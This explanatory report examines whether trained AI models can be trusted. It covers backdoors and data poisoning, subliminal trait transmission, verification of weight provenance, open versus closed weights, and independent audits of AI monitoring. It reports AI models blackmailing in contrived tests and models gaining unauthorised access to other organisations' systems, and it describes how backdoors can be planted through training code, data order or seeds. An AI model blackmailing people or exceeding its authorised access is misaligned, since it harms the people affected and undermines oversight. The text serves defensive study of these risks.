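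None of these experiments reproduced Thompson's full loop. A model would have to write a hidden flaw into the software used to train its successor, and that flaw would have to make the successor behave the same way, including writing the flaw again. BadSeek shows that a model can write planted flaws, and altered training software could certainly plant a backdoor. Combining the two looks possible in principle, but people could still read the flawed training code, unlike Thompson's compiled compiler.

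### Imperfect copies and behaviour nobody planted

Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor exactly, but training is less reliable. As an illustration, suppose a trait has a 0.9 probability of surviving each generation. The chance that it survives ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

and the chance that it survives thirty is about 4%. With exact copying, the probability for each generation is 1, and so is the probability after any number of them.

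Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned model generated. They trained another fresh copy on that copy's numbers, and so on for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the fine-tuned model always mentioned owls. The first copy did so 56% of the time and the tenth 21%, averaged over three such chains.

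After the first step, the rate fell by about 10% per generation on average, which is close to the illustration. None of the three chains lost the trait outright, whereas some do in the illustration. The trait weakened in all three, more slowly in later generations, and Vo and colleagues can't say whether it would eventually disappear. They chose two of the chains partly because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical teacher might pass on less.

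An auditor who relied on the students' answers could also have missed the preference. Without Qwen's default instructions, tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added a student's shift to the original model, also without the default instructions, that model mentioned owls 19% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether a model that shows no sign of a trait can still pass it on.

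A model can also acquire hidden behaviour that nobody planted, which has no counterpart in Thompson's story. Chen and colleagues searched the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for inputs on which compilation alone changed the model's answer. They looked for cases where a model's two most likely answers were almost tied, and found such inputs, which they call natural triggers, in 31 of the models. Ordinary compilers have accidental bugs too, but programmers can usually trace those to particular lines of code.

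Unplanned traits can also pass between models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes three "hereditary traits" in versions of Gemini trained only to imitate example answers: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in highly contrived tests. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* studies how open models pick up negative emotion and blackmail from other models.

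Thompson's advice to trust the people who wrote the software helps less with trained models, because honest developers with uncompromised tools can still release a model with traits they did not choose and may not know about. Even when they know about a trait, deleting the training examples that display it may not remove the trait. Google DeepMind found that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

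## Tracing weights back to the training that produced them

If nobody can read a model's weights well enough to rule out a backdoor, outsiders might instead check where the weights came from. Software users do this with signatures, build records and reproducible builds. Each has a counterpart for models, and the costs range from almost nothing for a signature to millions of dollars for a complete retraining.

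### Signatures and records

To sign a model, a developer first computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The developer then lists the hashes of the weights, settings and tokenizer in a format from OpenSSF, an open source security group, and puts one digital signature on the whole list. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software, which it developed with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. NVIDIA now signs the models in its catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite models. Users benefit only if somebody checks the signature, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking on download is still a manual step.

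A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this file. Checking it would reveal that someone had swapped the weights on a download site, but not that an employee had planted the "blue heron" backdoor before the company signed. Google writes that signing guarantees users can trust a model, assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy. That claim is too strong, because trustworthy infrastructure can still train a model on poisoned data.

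Many people run model files that the developer never signed. Fitting a large model on an ordinary computer requires quantizing it, or rounding each weight to a few bits, and the person who does this usually doesn't work for the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of quantized models. None recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to repeat the rounding with confidence, partly because the file format has no field for it. Debian, by contrast, can rebuild more than 96% of its packages bit for bit. The gap looks fixable, since Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four of the collections and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. But a match proves only that the rounding was faithful to the original weights, so a faithful conversion of malicious weights would also pass.

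Records of materials and steps show more about how a file was made than a signature does. The in-toto framework collects signed statements about each step of a process, and the SLSA framework records who built a file, with what settings and from what materials. A bill of materials lists the components, which for a model can include its datasets. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a list doesn't record which working session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it.

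All these records are claims by whoever made the model. Altered training software can add poisoned examples as it runs and still record the hash of the clean dataset, and every signature on the record will be valid. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such records as automatic proof of safety. To verify a record, someone has to repeat the work or demand a proof that it was done as recorded.

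### Why a second run gives different weights

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. A developer can publish the seed, the number from which a program generates all the others, but that may not be enough to reproduce the weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip.

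Arithmetic is a harder problem because adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the total, as the attack on deep-learning compilers showed. A graphics processor splits each long sum among many parallel units, and other chip models split it differently. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained networks on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type matched, but runs on different types produced different weights.

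*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing a language model among four chips instead of two changed some of its predictions before any training took place. The change affected 18 times as many predictions in a 4-bit number format as in a common 16-bit one.

An auditor could accept weights that match only approximately, but an attacker could then make changes small enough to pass. A scheme called proof-of-learning compares saved weights this way, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers that show how to fool it. Liu and Tsai had similar trouble with quantized files. Their statistical test could tell scattered tampering from ordinary rounding differences when the tampering affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but it missed a targeted edit to the table that turns words into numbers.

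### Making two runs match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues dealt with this by having the trainer log how it rounded. They did the arithmetic with extra digits and rounded the result after each layer. Suppose the trainer's chip calculates 2.4999 and the auditor's calculates 2.5001. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 2 and 3, so the trainer records that it rounded down and the auditor does the same. With this log, all three types of chip produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

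If the final weights differ, the auditor and trainer can find the step where their runs diverged by comparing hashes of the weights at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of 80,000 steps, this would take 17 comparisons.

The log gives a dishonest trainer some freedom, since n doubtful roundings allow up to 2ⁿ different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer couldn't use this freedom to insert a backdoor of their choice, because all of those models come from the correct data. That seems likely, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

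The company Gensyn made training exactly repeatable by fixing the order in which numbers are added in every sum. Its Open-1B model, released in September 2026, has 1.6 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips for about a month. Anyone can replay a training step on an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same result to the last bit. The method is about five times slower than standard training software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used only a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for the comparable OLMo 2 1B. Gensyn's model scored 50.1 on a set of standard tests, compared with 61.5 for Ai2's.

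Gensyn published a hash for every one of the run's 80,957 steps, and Donaghy and colleagues hope that volunteers will divide the checking among themselves. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 chips, which would take a single chip more than 20 minutes. Linus's law fits this task far better than it fits reading weights. Anyone who correctly replays a falsified step gets a hash that differs from the published one, so p is 1 for that reader and that step.

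But someone has to choose the falsified step to replay. Volunteers would need 80,957 replays to cover every step if they worked from a shared list, or about 960,000 on average if they picked steps at random. Checking most of the steps might not be enough. Sharif's draft internet standard cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of every size studied. A typical step of Open-1B's training processed about 3,500 documents, so 250 poisoned ones would fit into a single step, although they might work less well when concentrated there.

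Rhyner and colleagues found a way to get matching weights with much less overhead. Numbers in their 4-bit format have so few digits that a chip can usually add up their products without rounding, and an exact total is the same whatever the order of addition. Their software checks whether a total is certain to be exact and recalculates it more slowly if not. In a 200-step test on a model with eight billion parameters, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical weights. For three models of similar size, ensuring exact totals made each step take 12% to 60% longer on larger inputs. The test was short, but it suggests that Open-1B's fivefold overhead can be reduced.

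Developers also want repeatable training for their own purposes, such as finding bugs. *DASH* (2026) describes the practice as increasingly standard in industry, although it can slow one part of training, computing gradients for the attention mechanism, by up to 37.9%. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made the training of its V4 model deterministic from end to end. Outsiders can't check the weights by repeating the training unless they have the training data.

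Similar methods could help an auditor who has a model's weights check whether a service is really running that model, by reproducing one of the service's answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one method of making answers repeatable at first reduced a system's throughput by about 61.5%, and that a later version cut the loss to about 34%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from one type of network layer on three generations of NVIDIA chips.

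### Proofs that need no second run

A developer who can't publish the training data could offer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Such proofs take much longer to produce than to check. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked the final proof for a fine-tuning run in about 0.2 seconds. Producing the proof took about 17 seconds for each training step, even though the method adjusted only small correction tables like those in low-rank adaptation.

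*zkLLMPoT* (2026) needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove that models with between one and two billion parameters had processed 512 tokens correctly. At the faster rate, proving the same for the 400 billion tokens in Open-1B's full training run would take about 1,000 years on one such system, not counting the calculations that change the weights.

A complete proof would show that running certain code on data with a certain hash produced the weights. Customers still couldn't read that data, so they couldn't use the proof to find out whether the data contained false answers about blue herons.

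### Retraining a fully open model

Ai2's Olmo models show what outsiders can do when they have the training materials but can't reproduce the arithmetic exactly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the data, code, logs and checkpoints from every stage of training. An outsider can search the data, continue training from a checkpoint or repeat the whole recipe. Training the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour.

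For that price the outsider would get a similar model but not the same file. The arithmetic would differ, and the original run would be awkward to repeat because Ai2 restarted it after crashes, merged the weights from two parallel runs, and tried four learning rates (the η in the training formula) during one stage of fine-tuning. Other models also generated some of the training data, so someone tracing the weights to their origins would have to trace those models too.

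Smaller models are much cheaper to train. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published in November 2026, presents five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The main training phase takes about a day on eight NVIDIA B300 chips for the smallest model and about a week on 128 for the largest. At a rental price of $5 per chip per hour, that would cost about $1,000 for the smallest and nearly $110,000 for the largest. A university department could afford the first, and perhaps the second.

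### Comparing two models

If altered training software put the "blue heron" backdoor into a company's model, an outsider who retrained the model on the same clean data with trusted software would get a model without the backdoor. In diverse double-compiling, a difference between the two compiled files would expose the tampering. But the two models' weight files would differ almost everywhere even if the company were honest, so the outsider can only compare the models' answers.

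Suppose two models without backdoors give different answers to 5% of questions, and one question in a million mentions blue herons. If the outsider asks both models 100,000 questions, they will disagree on about 5,000. The chance that the backdoor caused even one of those disagreements is roughly 10%, and the outsider couldn't tell it from the rest. The retraining is still useful because the outsider could use the new model.

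Exact arithmetic would let auditors compare files again. Two teams could write their own training software, run it with the same data and seed on different chips, and expect the same weights. Open-1B doesn't yet allow this, because its audit relies on Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library. Auditors who all use that library are in the same position as Alice and Bob, who downloaded the same compromised compiler. The sums in Rhyner and colleagues' method have a single correct answer, so another team could write an independent version. Rhyner and colleagues ran their own software on both makes of chip, so they have not tested an independent version.

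McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes comparing models by the code they write. Several models answer the same programming request, and each then judges how natural the others' answers look. If model j gives the successive tokens of program i the probabilities P₁, P₂, … , Pₙ, its judgement is

L = (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) / n

For each program, the system averages these judgements from every model except the one that wrote it, then picks the program with the highest average. Code that only a compromised model would write should therefore score too low to be picked.

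Because the score is an average, a short malicious passage barely affects it. A program of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has L = −0.69. If an attacker changes five of them to tokens with a probability of 0.001, L falls only to −0.76. Differences in style between two honest programmers could easily change L by more than that. McDanel acknowledges that the malicious part has to be fairly large, and reports no experiment.

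The proposal also assumes that the models don't share the same flaws. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written by separate human teams often failed on the same inputs, though engineers had hoped their flaws would differ. Models that learn from much of the same public code may be even more alike. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also found overlapping failures among programs from 23 models, but traced most of them to weaknesses in the instructions.

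If every model has learned the same insecure habit, McDanel's method will prefer the insecure program, because it looks the most natural. This objection is weaker when someone has planted a backdoor in a single model, but it becomes strong again if the attacker poisoned web pages that several developers used for training. Comparing models is probably worthwhile as an extra check on code, but it can't replace a security review.

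### Who chooses the random numbers

Auditors could replay every step of a training run on honest data and still miss an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a simple network whose trainer had rigged the random numbers. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) showed that an attacker can also plant a backdoor just by changing the order of natural training examples.

A trainer can also try many ordinary seeds and keep the result they like best. With 1,000 attempts, they have a good chance of getting a trait that appears by luck in one run out of 1,000. This would be very expensive for a large model, but not for a short fine-tuning run. Open-1B used the seed 42, which many programmers choose by habit. Auditors can confirm that Gensyn used this seed, but they can't rule out that it tried others too.

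Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose calculating the random seed from the dataset, so that changing a single bit of the data completely changes the initial weights and the data order. This makes it very hard for a trainer to choose the order. But on its own, it would still let a trainer add a harmless space to one document, get a new seed and try again.

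Publicly verifiable randomness would fix this. The trainer first publishes C, a hash of the data, code and settings. At a time agreed in advance, a public source then releases a number R that nobody could have predicted or controlled, and everyone calculates

seed = H(C, R)

where H is a hash function. The trainer can't adapt the data to the seed, because R doesn't exist until after they have committed to C. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses an unpredictable seed for a related purpose, to stop people from presenting a model they prepared earlier as new work. Auditors should also generate the random numbers from the seed with their own software, since *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) identifies the random number generators in machine-learning systems as a target for attackers.

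A trainer who disliked the result could abandon the run and publish a new C. Preventing this would require a public log of every attempt, including failures. Developers who routinely try several settings, as Ai2 did, would have to explain why they kept one model and discarded the others.

### What a complete chain would establish

With a signature, a public seed and an independent replay of every step, outsiders would know which data and code had produced the file they were using, and that nobody had chosen the random numbers. Anything they learned about the training data would then be evidence about the weights. If they searched the text for "blue heron" and found nothing suspicious, they could rule out the simplest way of planting that backdoor.

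Donaghy and colleagues overstate what auditors can know when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Open-1B's published data contains about 332 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing even one. Someone who did read a poisoned document might not notice anything wrong, since student models in the subliminal learning experiments picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers. Even a perfectly documented model could have harmful traits that nobody planted, and people would still need to test its behaviour to find them.

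## Is keeping a model closed security through obscurity?

Outsiders can trace a model back to its training only if the developer publishes the training materials. Developers of closed models publish few of these, and critics accuse them of security through obscurity, which means relying mainly on secrecy about how a system works to protect it. To judge the accusation, we need to know which secrets a closed model's safety depends on.

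### Designs, keys and controlled access

One of Kerckhoffs's six requirements for military ciphers, as Hall and colleagues translate it, was that the system "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system being used".

Suppose two banks disguise their messages by writing every word backwards. Anyone who learns the trick can read every message the banks have sent, and the banks need a new cipher. If they use a modern cipher with a random 128-bit key instead, they can publish the design, because an enemy who knows it still has about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to try. If someone steals the key, the banks can choose another in a fraction of a second. Kerckhoffs accepted secrecy, but he wanted the secret to be something small that people could change whenever they liked.

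Controlled access differs from both a secret design and a secret key. A pharmacist asks for a prescription for morphine even though anyone can look up what the drug does. The pharmacy also keeps it behind a counter, records each sale and can turn customers away, and none of these controls depends on customers' ignorance. A company that runs a closed model controls access in much the same way when it screens requests on its own servers and closes the accounts of people who misuse the model.

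### The charge against closed models

The accusation of security through obscurity has four premises:

- The developer keeps important facts about the model secret.
- The model's safety depends on those secrets.
- Attackers will learn them sooner or later.
- Until then, the secrecy mainly hinders people who would have found and reported flaws.

Developers of closed models do keep secrets, but how much safety depends on those secrets, and how easily attackers can learn them, varies from one part of the model to another. Critics conclude from this secrecy that a closed model is less safe than it looks and that the developer should open it. Even if safety did depend on secrets that attackers could easily learn, that would show only that the developer needs some protection that doesn't rely on secrecy, which publishing the weights would not provide.

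### What fails when a part leaks

Many companies put standing instructions in front of every conversation, and users often coax models into repeating them. Suppose a shop tells its assistant never to refund more than $100. If the payment software enforces the limit, customers gain nothing by learning about the instruction. If only the instruction enforces it, a persistent customer may talk the model out of it, whether or not the instruction is secret. Companies should write these instructions as if everyone will read them. Anthropic has published the ones for its Claude apps since 2024.

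Secrecy is more useful for filters. An attacker with a copy of a filter can test millions of wordings on their own computers until one gets through. Without a copy, they have to send every attempt to the company. If they need 10,000 attempts and the company closes each account after 20, they will need 500 accounts. A determined attacker could overcome that obstacle. A company can also retrain a filter much more cheaply than the main model, so a filter's weights make a tolerable key. The company could publish the filter's design and error rate, and replace the weights if they leaked.

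Learning how a company trained its model gives an attacker no direct way around the safeguards. Secrecy about training methods mainly protects the company from its competitors, although it may also slow down people who want to build their own dangerous model.

Some safety test results are safer to publish than others. A list of prompts that currently defeat the safeguards would help attackers until the company fixed the problem. Customers would learn a lot from a statement that 3 attempts in 1,000 succeeded, while attackers would learn very little. Developers could also train a model to pass specific test questions, which is a reason to keep some of them private. Hall and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful just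 because people know how it works.

The weights are the hardest case. Imagine that a company publishes everything about its model except the weights. People who try to misuse the service still face the same filters and account checks, so controlled access survives. Outsiders can search the training text for "blue heron" and criticise the company's methods. But if the training is exactly repeatable, then

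weights = T(data, code, seed)

where T is the training process, and anyone who can pay for the computing can produce the missing file. To keep control of a dangerous model, the company would probably have to withhold some of the data or code as well. It could still publish its instructions, filter designs and test results.

Suppose the company publishes nothing and somebody steals the weights. The thief can run the model without the filters, fine-tune away its refusals and give copies to other people. They can also use the weights to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards on the company's own service. The company can't solve this by changing the key, the way the banks did. Training a new model would be very expensive, and the stolen one would still work.

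So the weights fail Kerckhoffs's test, and the critics are partly right. Protection against misuse does depend on keeping one large file secret, and that file makes a poor key. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the security of its weights among the measures that block harm, alongside sandboxing, which confines a model to a restricted environment. But publishing the weights would do the same damage as a theft, immediately and with certainty. If they were kept closed and the chance of theft were 5% a year, they would have an 86% chance of staying private for three years. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason for the company to plan for a theft, and perhaps not to build a model whose theft would be a catastrophe, but it isn't a reason to publish the weights.

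### What computer security can teach AI developers

Hall and colleagues argue for transparency, but they accept that obscurity helps in a narrow sense. If engineers build the best defences they can and then keep the details secret, attackers have to work out how the system operates before they can look for weaknesses. Relying on this secrecy is dangerous because it gives the engineers a false sense of security. They add that secrecy tends to make designs worse over time, since fewer people point out mistakes.

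One of their examples shows how a system can be partly open. The US standards agency NIST chooses new cryptographic methods through competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description of its method for others to attack. Companies then use the winning methods inside products whose overall design they keep secret. An AI developer could similarly publish its filter designs or monitoring method for others to criticize without releasing a model.

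Hall and colleagues also recommend that developers publish threat models, which set out the attacks a system should withstand and those it may not. They think AI researchers have paid too little attention to the second part. In an honest threat model, the "blue heron" company might state that its tests would catch a model that often gives false answers, but not one that gives them only after a secret phrase. Publishing this wouldn't help an attacker much.

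Hall and colleagues' main case study is about anonymised data. Organisations including Netflix published records with the names removed, believing that nobody could identify the people in them, but researchers then did. Hall and colleagues credit these public attacks with changing how organisations handle data and with leading to differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a published statistic reveals about any one person. The case is good evidence for letting outsiders attack a method, but it is also a warning about publishing, because, as the paper notes, nobody could take the data back.

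The paper finds several differences between AI and other systems. Security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it, but a model's training data shapes its behaviour, and publishing that data may expose people's personal information. It is also less clear whom a researcher should tell about a flaw. If a model repeats someone's private details, the developer, the owner of the data and the person concerned may want different things.

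The comparison is weakest on misuse. Hall and colleagues point out that security researchers have long defended encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor because the same features that criminals use also protect dissidents and journalists. They call the parallel with AI limited, and say that fears of AI threatening human existence have no equivalent in security. They also find little agreement on which kinds of access transparency requires. Their paper therefore supports publishing more about closed models, but it doesn't settle whether to publish weights.

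### Anderson's equivalence argument

Opponents of open source software have long objected that attackers can read published code too. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. His *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* gives a later version of the argument.

Suppose that a program has many bugs and that a tester with the source code finds bug i at an average rate of rᵢ per hour. After t hours of testing, the chance that nobody has found that bug is exp(−rᵢt). If the developers fix each bug as soon as they find it, an attacker who starts looking at that point will find flaws at a rate of

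F(t) = r₁ exp(−r₁t) + r₂ exp(−r₂t) + …

Easy bugs add little to this total because the testers have probably removed them, and very hard bugs add little because the attacker is unlikely to find them either. Most of the danger comes from bugs that take around t hours to find, and each of these adds at most about 0.37/t. If the program has roughly as many bugs that take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as bugs that take 1,000 to 10,000, and so on, the total is approximately

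F(t) ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with.

Closing the program makes every bug L times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing now achieve only as much as t/L hours did before, so an attacker with the source code would find flaws at a rate of

K/(t/L) = LK/t

But the attacker doesn't have the source code either, and works L times more slowly. Dividing by L gives K/t again.

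For example, let K = 10, t = 10,000 hours and L = 5. In the open program, an attacker finds a flaw about every 1,000 hours. The closed program has enough extra bugs that an attacker with the source would find one every 200 hours. Without the source, the search takes five times as long, so the attacker again finds one every 1,000 hours.

Anderson thought the choice could still matter in practice. His proof assumes many independent bugs, which people find at random and developers fix immediately. It is useful because it directs attention to whatever upsets the balance in a particular case.

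One such factor is that a closed developer's own staff can still see everything. Suppose they test for d hours with full access, and outsiders test for o hours. Extending Anderson's formula, the rate at which attackers find flaws is

open: K/(d + o)

closed: K/(Ld + o)

Let d = 1,000 and o = 10,000, with K and L as before. Attackers find a flaw every 1,100 hours in the open system and every 1,500 hours in the closed one, so closing the system helps slightly. But if secrecy or legal threats drive away the outside testers, o falls to zero and attackers find a flaw in the closed system every 500 hours. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws. A company that keeps its model closed and also scares off researchers may therefore be less secure than if it had done neither.

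*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* also describes how vendors behave when nobody can see their mistakes. Anderson gave one company nine months to fix a flaw before publication, and the company spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. Secrecy can also hide a whole class of weaknesses. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs attracted little outside attention for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

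### When one side doesn't have to search

The equivalence also assumes that attackers have to look for flaws, but the employee who planted the "blue heron" backdoor already knows the phrase. Closing the model slows down everyone trying to find the backdoor, but not the employee. Secrecy clearly hurts defenders here, and the company's customers have to hope that its own staff will find the problem.

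With misuse, the advantage is reversed. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime, and has its weights, doesn't need a bug in the safeguards. They can train the safeguards away. If that takes h hours, the rate at which they succeed is roughly

K/t + 1/h

Testing reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With K = 10, t = 10,000 and h = 10, an attacker gets past the safeguards in about 10 hours, and would still need only about 10 hours if defenders had tested the model for a million hours. Under controlled access, the second term disappears unless somebody steals the weights or the company offers fine-tuning without proper checks.

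Misuse through a closed service is still hard to prevent, for a reason Anderson gives. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, and has only a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker finds. If a model's safeguards have a very large number of small, unrelated gaps, fixing them one at a time won't help much. A company would do better to watch for people who seem to be searching for gaps, which it can do only if they have to use its servers.

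### Swire's conditions for disclosure

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to explain why computer scientists reject security through obscurity while soldiers warn that "loose lips sink ships". He asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, and named each combination.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
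|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The open source case depends on three assumptions: disclosure tells attackers little they don't already know, it improves the design of the defence, and it spreads the improvement to others who need it. Swire thinks secrecy is more useful than open source advocates admit, because one or more of these assumptions often fails. The security blog Shostack + Friends objects that Swire is too strict in supposing that attackers must already know everything, since it may be enough that they know what they need.

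Swire also explains why secrecy works less well for computers than for armies. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first soldier, but the others will walk around it. Attackers can usually try to break software repeatedly with almost no effort, and they learn something from each attempt. Anyone can open an account and test a model's filters and instructions this way. Stealing weights from a well-guarded company is more like attacking a military base, because each attempt takes a lot of effort and a failed one may alert the guards.

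Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders need the information, the friendly ones can't be told separately, and nobody has the authority to make them all act. The owners of modified open-weight models fit this description well, while a company that runs its own model can install a fix by itself. The case for disclosing a flaw therefore depends partly on how the developer released the model.

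In Swire's terms, a filter's error rate falls under open source, and a working attack that nobody has fixed falls under information sharing. The weights of a highly capable model also seem to fall under information sharing, because both defenders and attackers could learn a lot from them. It may be best to give only some people access to those weights.

### The 2026 open letter and its critics

In July 2026 a large group of companies published an open letter in favour of open weights. The Linux Foundation signed it, as did Cisco, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others, and *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) explains the foundation's reasons. According to the letter, open weights carry real risks, but governments should respond by strengthening the open ecosystem, not by prohibiting open-weight models.

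The Linux Foundation draws on the security tradition when it writes that "transparency has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". That holds for much of software, though the record of many-eyes review is mixed. It is also a better argument for publishing training data than for publishing weights, which nobody can fully read. The foundation is more persuasive about who controls the tools of defence. When attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability and assurance that a supplier won't refuse to help. The foundation cites an attack on Hugging Face, whose staff could not use closed models to respond and had to analyse the attack with open ones.

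The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that defenders benefit from capable open models, but it doesn't show that every model should be open. Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted version, though those teams would still depend on the developer's permission, possibly in the middle of an emergency. The foundation concedes that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

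Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, it issued a statement supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". This argument for controlled access would make sense even if the company published everything about how its models work. The post calls the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Anthropic didn't say what should happen then.

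The same essay also criticises the open side, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to hack. It still opposes a ban on open weights for now. It argues that open weights are the only way for people to truly own the AI they use, and that governments will act quickly after the first serious incident, so safety advocates shouldn't use up their influence pushing for a ban before then.

Waiting would be sensible if the first incident were small and the remedy still worked afterwards. The essay admits that bioterrorism might not give such a warning, because attempts are rare and AI is improving fast. A later ban would also leave existing copies in circulation. The essay estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. Keeping weights private may therefore give the world about six months to prepare for a new ability, but it helps much less once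 an open model can do the same thing.

### What METR learned from private access

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a closed developer uses that time well. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter, and revised an assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Customers sending ordinary prompts would have had little chance of noticing such a gap.

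METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report using the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

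Examples that appeared only in the private version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring. The omission hid a weakness in the defences from potential critics, which is the kind of harm that critics of obscurity predict. But attackers might have found the examples useful too, so it doesn't follow that Anthropic should have published them in full.

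Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks. However, the review was fairly light. METR only read what Anthropic had written about itself in an internal report, which is much less thorough than inspecting the company's models.

METR's other reviews show that private access doesn't always lead to the same verdict. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that an earlier report generally represented its evidence clearly. Two months later, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that models that automate research pose very low risk.

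### Deep access without publication

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

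In the extended version of Anderson's formula, an auditor who works for a hours with full access changes the closed system's rate to

K/(L(d + a) + o)

With L = 5, each hour of auditing is worth five hours of outside testing, and attackers gain nothing from the audit. Auditing is therefore an attractive way to avoid choosing between openness and secrecy. When researchers at Anthropic tested auditing teams on a model with a hidden objective, only the teams with deep access found the objective.

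The arrangement can help before an auditor has read anything, because preparing evidence for somebody else can turn up what an internal search missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

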